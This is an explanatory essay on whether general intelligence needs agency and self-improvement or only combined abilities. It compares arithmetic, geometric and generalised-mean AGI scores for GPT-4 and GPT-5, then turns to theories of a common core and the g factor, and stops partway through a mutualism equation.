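# Does general intelligence require agency and self-improvement, or only the right combination of abilities?

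## What the question asks

General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a very wide range of cognitive tasks well. Most adults can follow a recipe, settle a quarrel, check a bill and learn a new job in a few months. A chess program lacks that breadth, however well it plays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the breadth and skill of a typical educated adult. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that far exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive domains.

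Researchers define AGI and ASI differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. An earlier Google DeepMind scale compares the machine with individual people. Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of Berkeley says it doesn't exist in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities and some abilities interfere with each other. For example, the traits that let young children learn fast and flexibly also make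 them poor long-term planners.

By December 2026, AI systems have produced a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. They have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These are three of the examples that Genewein and colleagues list. The systems' skills are uneven, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, reports that the company's Claude models match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remain far behind them in choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

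Forecasters care what general intelligence consists of because it determines what they should extrapolate. If better component abilities are enough, growth in computing power is a reasonable guide. Genewein and colleagues put that growth at about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms. If the next steps depend on AI improving AI, growth could speed up, or it could stall at whatever part of research machines do badly. Current evidence is mixed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR, which found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam counters that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work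 than the benchmark-based forecasts predict.

### Ten faculties

A component ability is a capacity that one can test separately, such as memory or inference. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) uses psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide general intelligence into ten such abilities. Eight are basic, and two are composites that draw on several of the others.

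| Faculty | Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | basic | taking in and processing information from the environment, text included |
| Generation | basic | producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | basic | focusing on particular stimuli, thoughts or demands |
| Learning | basic | acquiring knowledge and skill from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | basic | storing and retrieving information over time |
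| Reasoning | basic | drawing valid conclusions and making inferences |
| Metacognition | basic | knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | basic | setting goals, planning, holding back habitual responses, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | composite | finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain |
| Social cognition | composite | interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

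The framework concerns what a system can do, regardless of its internal mechanism, compared with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. Burnell and colleagues offer the list as a starting point. They expect some human faculties to matter little for machines, and machines to develop abilities that are not on it.

Anyone who has used a chatbot has seen it handle language, generate text and draw inferences. Of these three abilities, only generation appears on the list under its own name. Inference falls under reasoning, which includes deduction, induction, analogy, mathematical reasoning and abduction (working back from observations to their likeliest explanation). Language is split among four abilities. Understanding a sentence falls under perception, producing one under generation, and picking up a new language under learning, while the languages a system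 already knows are part of its memory.

The list already includes much of what people mean when they say that abilities are not enough. It includes learning from reward and punishment, executive functions such as setting a goal, keeping to it and planning the steps, and forms of generation such as moving a robot arm and operating a computer. Someone who holds that general intelligence needs "only the right combination of abilities", and means these ten, is therefore asking for a system that can pursue goals and learn. However, none of the ten is the ability to rewrite oneself, and Burnell and colleagues treat what a system tends to do separately from what it can do. Some of the disputed abilities are also poorly covered by tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), who announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, name learning and executive functions among the five faculties with the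 largest gaps in evaluation.

### Agency

Agency means selecting and carrying out actions over time in pursuit of goals, with feedback from the world. It comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, measure it along four dimensions: autonomy (how far the system acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can handle, and the range of domains in which it can act. Their autonomy scale has six steps, from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses overlapping criteria, by which a system is more agentic the less instruction it needs on how to reach a goal, the more directly it affects the world, the more it behaves as if it had an objective, and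 the further ahead it plans.

Autonomy and efficacy depend on the setting as much as on the machine. Under the definition that Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) adopt in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a language model counts as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when a programmer calls it once. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Whether "the AI" has agency therefore depends on whether the phrase means the model alone or the model with its harness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, though they admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

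Being able to pursue a goal also differs from tending to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned that difference into a number:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of one's abilities − random result)

In one test of goal-directedness, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a handful of blocks, using a measuring action that gave noisy readings. Suppose, with invented figures, that random choice yields a 15 cm tower, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm. It has gained 1 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it does as well as that skill allows. Models from early 2025 mostly scored below 1. They estimated a block's height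 reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task, often because they took too few measurements. Those models are long out of date, but a failure at a long task may still come from either a missing ability or an ability that the system did not use.

### Four things called self-improvement

A programming agent that writes a function, reads the error message and corrects the function is learning within a task. It loses what it learned when the session ends unless something stores it.

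If the agent avoids the same error next month, it has done some continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training ends. The lesson may be stored in a file of notes or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or from the text in front of them, and they think a robust system should also keep what it learns.

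A system self-modifies when it changes its own weights, code or procedures to perform better. For example, the programming agent might edit its harness so that it always runs the tests before submitting its work. Self-modification overlaps with continual learning, since a change to the weights can be both. But *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2015 classification by Roman Yampolskiy in which "self-modification" doesn't require improvement and includes computer viruses that alter their own code.

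Recursive improvement is AI research done by AI, where each gain raises the capacity to make further gains. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts improvement as recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, using three symbols. S is everything lasting about the system (its computing base, memory, tools and weights), U is the procedure that proposes changes to S, and J is the evaluator that guides the choice among them. An agent can go on changing S for years while U and J stay fixed. The process becomes recursive when the changes reach U or J. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a borderline case. It rewrites its own code, tests the results and keeps an archive of varied versions to build on, but the survey notes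 that systems of this sort may still rely on a fixed procedure for generating and judging the modifications.

Self-improvement does not require a single machine that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of AI improving AI can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, though a growing share of AI labour does not by itself prove that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point. METR's finding in November concerned faster research with human researchers still in control. AI can therefore be speeding up AI research without meeting Anthropic's stronger condition.

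### Three meanings of "requires"

Agency or self-improvement might be part of what "general intelligence" means. Either might instead be needed to produce general intelligence, even if the finished system could do without it. Or it might be needed to use general intelligence effectively.

On the first reading, the answer depends largely on which definition of AGI one adopts. OpenAI's charter, as Scientific American quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system without autonomy fails no matter how good its answers are. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, likewise required "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown at the system's creation. By contrast, four scholars at the University of California San Diego hold that AGI has already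 arrived and that growing autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, according to Johnson, writing for the university in 2026. No experiment will settle this disagreement, because the two sides could accept every test result and still apply the term differently, but the causal and practical readings are open to evidence.

Whether medical intelligence requires agency depends on whether the question is about what that intelligence is, how it is acquired or how it is used. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment directly through connected devices. Developers could train a system by letting it treat millions of simulated patients and learn from the outcomes, then freeze it and allow it only to answer doctors' questions. If diagnostic intelligence means giving correct diagnoses, it does not include agency,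 since the frozen system answers as well as before. Agency still helped produce the skill, because the system learned by acting and observing the results, though textbooks and case records might also have been enough, which is an empirical question. Using the diagnoses to cure patients does require agency, because someone has to order the tests, watch the fever and change the dose, but that can be the doctor.

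Self-improvement can also refer either to what a system does now or to the process that produced it. A frozen model no longer learns anything lasting, but an enormous amount of learning went into producing it. Genewein and colleagues similarly compare AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to do well in any computable environment, with a model's architecture and training method together, not with the trained model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm.

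### Adding and multiplying

If agency is one more ability, how much its absence matters depends on how abilities combine. Strength in one ability offsets weakness in another if the combination is additive, meaning that overall ability is a sum or an average. If the combination is multiplicative, overall ability is a product or the root of a product, so one ability near zero pulls the result towards zero.

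Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on one ability and 10 on another. The arithmetic mean adds the scores, giving (90 + 10) ÷ 2 = 50. The geometric mean multiplies them, giving the square root of 90 × 10, or 30. A system that scores 50 on both abilities gets 50 either way. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats the two formulas as points on a single scale of compensability, the degree to which strong abilities make up for weak ones.

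The choice of formula also affects which ability is more worth improving. Adding ten points to either ability raises the arithmetic mean to 55. The geometric mean rises to about 42 if the points go to the weak ability, but only to about 32 if they go to the strong one. Under the geometric mean, the weak ability is therefore the bottleneck, the part that limits the whole system.

If agency scores 10 and the nine other abilities each score 90, the arithmetic mean is 82 and the geometric mean is about 72. If agency scores 0, the arithmetic mean falls only to 81, but the geometric mean falls to 0.

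## Do abilities add up or multiply?

Researchers have applied both kinds of formula to the same real models, and the results differed almost as much as the 81 and 0 in the agency example.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed method for averaging abilities. It defines AGI as matching the abilities of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory from statistical patterns in more than a century of mental tests, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. The list overlaps with Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, but it includes three memory abilities and omits metacognition.

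Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a total of 100% means AGI. The table shows each ability on its own scale from 0 to 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
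| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI score (average)** | **27** | **57** |

The points come from smaller tests. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. For long-term memory storage, a tester might ask the model to summarise the ending of a novel draft it read the day before, or to repeat an address from earlier in the day. Neither model earned any points for this ability. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but not datasets, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

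Both models are now old, but in August 2026 the official web page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 with an agentic harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he gives no measured score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident in those figures.

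### Why average?

Averaging favors breadth because each ability's score is capped at 100. A system that proves research theorems gets the same 100 for mathematics as one that can only do the algebra and calculus expected of an educated adult. Once a system scores 100 in mathematics, it can raise its average only by improving at something else.

An average also changes smoothly, and each change can be traced to particular abilities. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4: seven from reasoning, six each from mathematics and hearing, four each from vision and from reading and writing, two from working memory, and one from general knowledge. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores, both models would get 0, and the total would show none of the improvement between 2023 and 2025.

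A third attraction of an average is that it allows for substitutes for a weak ability. A programmer can put a whole codebase into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, so the model does not have to remember it from last week. Someone who needs reliable facts can connect the model to a search engine. If these substitutes work, a low memory score is less serious than it looks, and a formula that cuts the total to almost nothing because of it is too harsh.

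Hendrycks and colleagues distrust these substitutes, which they call "capability contortions". Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and cannot handle tasks that accumulate days or weeks of material. Search retrieves documents, but it does not let the system build up a memory of its own experience. They argue that these workarounds make a system look more general than it is and can mislead people about when AGI will arrive.

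The substitutes also support averaging less than they first seem to, because each one makes up for only particular weaknesses. A long context can stand in for lasting memory over an afternoon, but skill at calculus can't stand in for it at all. Yet a system that forgets everything still gets ten points added to its total for full marks in mathematics.

The strongest doubts about the average come from the people who proposed it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose horsepower is limited by its weakest components, and they describe several components of 2025 models as highly defective. Khoja and Hiscott likewise write that a full system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". In a sum, however, a component that scores zero loses ten points whether the other nine are excellent or poor. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 but has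 no long-term memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They warn that the total could mislead, recommend publishing the full profile beside it, and acknowledge that weights other than 10% each could be reasonable.

### From the average to the weakest link

Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, takes the engine comparison more literally. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* he argues that general intelligence means adequate ability everywhere, so a formula should respond strongly to gaps. His tool is the generalised mean, a single formula that includes the arithmetic and geometric means as special cases. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is:

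score(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p. The exponent p sets the compensability. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because 1/p would mean dividing by zero, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so the geometric mean is used for that case. The table applies the formula to the earlier pair of scores, 90 and 10, and gives Fourati's results for the two models.

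| Exponent p | Name | 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | between arithmetic and geometric | 40 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| −∞ | minimum | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who drives out at 90 km/h and returns on the same road at 10 km/h averages 18 km/h, the harmonic mean of the two speeds, because the slow leg takes most of the time. More negative exponents give the low score even more influence, and at minus infinity only the lowest score counts.

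Fourati averages the result over all exponents from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24. He leaves out exponents below −1 because they bring the result closer to the minimum, which is a poor measure of progress since it changes only when the weakest ability improves.

The range is a choice too, and it has a large effect when a model has a zero somewhere. GPT-5's curve is almost flat at nothing for negative exponents, so half of the range contributes hardly anything. On Fourati's inputs, averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give about 46. (That figure is an original calculation, as are the others below that this section does not attribute to a source.)

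Fourati cites other benchmarks as some outside support for his measure. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, which is closer to its 24 on his measure than to its average of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard reasoning test, close to its 7 on his measure. That agreement has not held up. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Anthropic model of that name scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 at the same effort setting. If benchmarks like these tracked the coherence of a whole mind, the same model would be both highly coherent and very uneven. A puzzle test covers only a few abilities, and its scores depend on how hard its makers made it, so the match with a ten-ability index in 2025 was probably a coincidence.

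The choice of formula matters even when no score is zero. Fourati also applied his measure to 17 benchmarks from late 2025. In the scores he lists, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (40 against 42). This is mainly because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Which model counts as the better generalist therefore depends on whether a near-failure on one of 17 tests should weigh more than somewhat higher scores elsewhere.

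### When a specialist beats a generalist

Even if abilities multiply, the most powerful system need not be a balanced one, as Stuart Armstrong showed in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). His model scores a system's social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100, and the system's power is the product of the three scores. The product reflects Wei Dai's argument that a being with very little of one kind of intelligence would lose to a more rounded rival.

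Armstrong then added the effort of building each system. Suppose that these three are equally hard to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist wins even though the abilities multiply. Its scores add up to 110, and spreading those points evenly would give a power of about 49,000, roughly twenty times the specialist's. Multiplication therefore favours balance among systems with the same total score. But a developer has to choose among systems that cost the same, and a balanced system may be more expensive.

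Armstrong suggested that high social intelligence might depend on a delicate arrangement that extra spatial ability would upset. In Scientific American, Gopnik described a similar trade-off in children, who learn fast but plan badly. Armstrong also assumed that specialists are hard to combine, and the specialist's victory in his example depends heavily on that assumption. Putting a 100-5-5 system and a 5-100-5 system into one brain yields only 21-21-5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. Combining them without loss would yield 100-100-5, for a power of 50,000.

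Wei Dai's evolutionary argument supports the opposite view. People can specialise in thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, but evolution did not produce a separate species for each one. This suggests that starting with a general learner is a good way to get a specialist. Armstrong replied that most animal minds are extremely specialised, and that humans may have succeeded because even a modest amount of understanding and planning is very useful. A commenter added that even a purely narrow system gains some general intelligence when a human works with it, because the person supplies what the machine lacks.

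The AGI scores are limited evidence, but they give little support to Armstrong's trade-off. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten abilities improved and none got worse. His argument about effort still holds, though, because points are harder to gain in some abilities than in others. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps, but thought long-term memory would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. An average counts ten points of memory and ten points of hearing as equal progress, however hard each is to achieve.

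### Raising GPT-5's memory from 0 to 30

Improving the weakest ability has a different effect when scores are multiplied than when they are added, as GPT-5's scores illustrate. They are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, where the 0 is for long-term memory storage. The scores add up to 570, so their arithmetic mean is 57, but their product is 0, so their geometric mean is also 0.

Suppose a developer raises the model's memory score from 0 to 30 and changes nothing else. The sum rises to 600 and the arithmetic mean to 60. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product, rises from 0 to about 54. Raising speed from 30 to 60 instead would also have brought the arithmetic mean to 60, but would have left the geometric mean at 0.

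Fourati ran the same thought experiment with an imagined "GPT-6?" model. With his inputs, the area-based score would rise from 24 to about 55. One modest improvement in one of ten abilities would therefore raise the score more than all the changes from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did.

A jump of that size looks like strong evidence about bottlenecks, but much of it comes from the treatment of zero. To avoid a total of 0, anyone who uses a geometric mean has to replace a zero score with some small number, or floor. The floor then does a great deal of work:

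| Value used for long-term memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 54 |
| 1% | 57 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 57 | 31 |
| 0.0001% | 57 | 15 |
| exactly 0 | 57 | 0 |

Each tenfold cut in the floor lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth, however low the floor already is. No test of memory could tell 0.1% from 0.0001%, yet the geometric mean is twice as high with the first floor as with the second. With a floor of 1%, adding the modest memory raises the geometric mean from 39 to 54. This is still five times the gain in the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean no longer starts at zero.

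Fourati's figures need two small corrections before they are compared with these. His inputs for GPT-5 total 58 instead of 57, which implies a working-memory score of 50, but the sub-scores in his appendix give 40. He also states the floor in two ways. His main formula uses scores from 0 to 100 with a floor of 0.000001, while his appendix converts the scores to proportions between 0 and 1 and keeps the same number, which makes the floor 0.0001%. He must have used the second version, because it gives GPT-5 the geometric mean he reports, 16, while the first would give about 10.

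He describes the floor as the smallest competence that a test could detect. A more realistic floor of 1% or so would raise GPT-5's area-based score from 24 to about 36. This doesn't justify using the average, since 36 is still far below 57, but it does make "24% of the way to AGI" a poor reading of the score.

### What counts as zero

Multiplying ability scores makes sense only if a score of zero means that the ability is absent. Unlike lengths and weights, test scores often have no such zero, because a score of zero depends on which questions the test contains.

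Suppose that system A scores 10 and 90 on two 100-question tests, and system B scores 40 on both. B has the higher geometric mean, 40 against 30. Now add 50 easy questions to each test, all of which both systems answer correctly. A scores 60 and 140, and B scores 90 on both. A's geometric mean is now about 92 and B's is 90, so the order has reversed although neither system has changed. A has the higher arithmetic mean both times.

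GPT-5's zero for memory storage may not mean it has no such ability. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the models lack "appreciable" storage and score "near 0%", and they award only whole points, so a faint ability can also appear as 0. Whether the ability is faint or absent makes little difference to an average.

Some zeros result only from how scores are rescaled. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) ranks organisations by how efficiently they use tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It rescales each measure so that the best organisation gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however well the worst performs. Its geometric version therefore also needs a floor, which is set at one billionth. With only three measures, an organisation that came last on one and first on the other two would score 0.001 out of 1. Its zero would disappear if an organisation that did even worse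 on that measure joined the ranking.

Dividing abilities more finely also produces more zeros. Fourati applied the geometric mean inside each of the ten abilities and found that GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 to 19, or to 5 if every sub-test counted equally. The cause was a zero on "adaptation", the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, which carries one of the ten points for reasoning. Hearing fell from 60 to almost nothing because GPT-5 had failed the tests of phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement. Fourati takes these drops as a sign that the original scores were inflated. They could equally be a sign of a problem with multiplying scores, since every person would score zero on some skill if the list were long enough.

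Multiplying scores gives implausible results for people even when only the ten broad abilities are counted. A blind adult who scored 100 on everything else would have an arithmetic mean of 90 but a geometric mean of 0, and few would accept that such a person had no general intelligence. So low a score might be reasonable for a machine that has to inspect bridges by camera, but a measure of general intelligence shouldn't fall to 0 because one ability is missing.

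### What counts as a point

The arithmetic mean needs a point on one test to count as much as a point on another, though unlike the geometric mean it doesn't need a true zero. System A, with scores of 10 and 90, beats system B, with 40 and 40, by 50 to 40 on the arithmetic mean. If a point on the second test should count for only a fifth as much, A's scores become 10 and 18, B's become 40 and 8, and B wins by 24 to 14. The geometric mean puts B ahead in both cases, because rescaling a test multiplies both systems' results by the same factor.

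*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates the problem of comparing scores across abilities from compensability, which is whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Putting a legal score and a quantitative score on a common scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show that a rise of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement in both. Equal weights don't solve this either, because if systems differ widely on one ability and hardly at all on another, the first will largely determine their ranking even when both count for 10%. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 70 points apart on reasoning and 10 points apart on general knowledge, so reasoning contributed seven times as much to the gap between their total scores.

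One remedy, proposed by Burnell and colleagues, is to record the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives every faculty the same unit. A system that outperforms nobody may still have a good deal of the ability, so a score of zero doesn't mean zero ability, and percentiles therefore fit an average better than a product. Burnell and colleagues keep the ten percentiles as a profile instead of combining them into one total. They ask whether a system is above the human median on every faculty, which is a version of the weakest-link test.

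### Different tasks, different rules

Reynolds's second requirement is that gains in one component may properly offset failures in another. Whether this holds depends on what the score is for. A weighted sum can be acceptable for describing how a system did on a set of tests, but not when the intended use has a bottleneck or an error that nothing can excuse. In his invented example, a law firm tests an AI assistant that drafts research memos. If the assistant cites a case that cannot be found, the firm rules it out for that kind of request, however high its quantitative score. If the firm wants to use the assistant for two kinds of request, success on one does not excuse failure on the other.

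The structure of a task often suggests how abilities combine. On an exam with separate questions, the marks add. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and the steps fail independently, the chances of success multiply. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time would then finish the job only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). When either of two methods is enough, the system fails only if both fail. A system that recalls a fact correctly 60% of the time and finds it by search 70% of the time will get it by at least one method 88% of the time, provided that the two fail independently and it can recognise a right answer.

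One ability can also change how well the others work. Suppose the ten-step system notices each failure and can retry that step once. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole job about 90%. Noticing one's own errors is part of metacognition, and here it raises the chance of success at all ten steps rather than adding an eleventh. Neither an average nor a product of separate scores accounts for this interaction.

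General intelligence covers a wide range of tasks, so a missing ability should make a system fail the tasks that need it without affecting the rest. Burnell and colleagues say, roughly, that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will probably be unable to do some of the real-world tasks that most people can do. Suppose that 30 of 100 representative tasks need lasting memory, and that a system scored on ten abilities is perfect at all of them except lasting memory, which it lacks. It succeeds at 70 tasks. The arithmetic mean of its ability scores, 90, is too high, and the geometric mean, 0, is far too low. The right figure depends on how many tasks need the missing ability and on whether a tool or a person can supply it, and neither mean takes this into account.

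The disagreement also shrinks as systems improve. Since no ability can score above 100, every version of the generalised mean reaches 100 only when all ten abilities do, so the additive and multiplicative views agree on which systems score 100. They also nearly agree just below 100. Even with perfect scores on the other nine abilities, a system needs at least 50 on its weakest to average 95, and about 60 for a geometric mean of 95. A system that scores above 95, as Khoja forecasts, therefore can't have amnesia, even though the forecast uses a simple average.

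At lower scores, the formula strongly affects how far away AGI appears to be. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whether a system meets a definition depends largely on choices hidden in the wording, such as which humans it must match and at which tasks. The rule for combining scores is another such choice. One rule gives GPT-5 a score of 57 and another gives it 24, based on nearly the same test results, so a reader who sees only one number might conclude either that most of the work is done or that most of it remains.

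For agency, the task-based view gives a more useful answer than either 81 or 0. A system without agency fails only the tasks that require it to act on its own over time, and we can't find out how many such tasks there are by choosing an averaging rule.

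## Is there a common core, and what does the evidence show?

Averages and products both start from a list of separate abilities. Some theorists reject the list because they think one core capacity produces most of the abilities on it. If they are right, developers who improve that capacity also improve the abilities it produces. If not, developers have to build each ability more or less separately, and any one of them may limit the whole system.

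### One capacity or many?

The case for a common core usually begins with a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large, yet humans learn to design bridges, play the violin and prove theorems, none of which they evolved an instinct for. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky infers that these pursuits rely on much of the same underlying mental work, and that humans are better at that work than chimpanzees. He defines general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation", and the online essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* adopts the phrase. The core could still consist of several mechanisms, as long as the same ones are used in many domains.

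Thane Ruthenis defends a stricter version in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, where a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ruthenis compares this to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of it can't make up the difference by running faster. Ruthenis thinks humans have a comparable property because they can keep forming new abstractions (an experienced chess player sees a strategy where a beginner sees single moves) and can immediately use them in plans.

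Critics reply that ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and that adding planning algorithms has not made them generally intelligent. They also suggest that humans outperform chimpanzees because language and culture let each generation start from what earlier ones learned. The theory is also hard to test. Ruthenis accepts that a new core might be weak and seldom used, and a system with such a core would behave much like one without it. Ruthenis thought language models had no core, and explained their skill by a vast stock of learned templates with slots to fill. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians, which makes templates a less convincing explanation. A defender of the theory could still answer that the core has now formed, or that templates can do more than anyone expected.

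Yudkowsky himself once warned AI researchers against looking for a single essence of intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of subsystems that depend on one another, each with its own internal job. It compares them to organs. Removing someone's heart stops the whole body rather than making it less efficient. If every ability were like a heart, multiplying the ability scores would be the right way to combine them. But GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage and full marks for mathematics, so at least one ability on the list of Hendrycks and colleagues is not like a heart.

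*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* frames the dispute as a question about how far improvement transfers between domains. If one algorithm handles most real problems, a system that gets better at prediction in one domain should improve in many others, whereas an ensemble of narrow problem-solvers should improve mostly in that domain. The essay tentatively favours the ensemble, mainly because of evidence from the brain. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition impairs object recognition but spares face recognition. But in people born blind, the visual cortex handles other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests a more general way of learning. One commenter proposed a middle position, in which a general process builds specialised ones as new tasks come up. Practising chess would then do little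 for a player's go, but improving the general process would help the player learn both games faster.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, compares intelligence to a biological species. Members of a species share many traits because reproduction and common ancestry keep the traits together. Reynolds similarly treats general intelligence as a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold the set together under strain. For example, when stress impairs people's working memory, they rely on what they already know. Reynolds would therefore test whether a system keeps its pattern of strengths when conditions change, retains what it learns from one session to the next, and corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts.

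### Three explanations of the g factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary and rotating shapes in the mind. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and hundreds of studies have found it since. Psychologists summarise it with the g factor, a single score that captures what the tests have in common. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's results.

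The simplest explanation is a common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a set of poor thermometers, whose readings agree because they all respond to the same temperature. But g might be like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without affecting their performance.

Mutualism gives the index view a mechanism. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) introduced the idea that abilities help each other grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason and better reasoning makes new words easier to learn. The equation comes from ecology:

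growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

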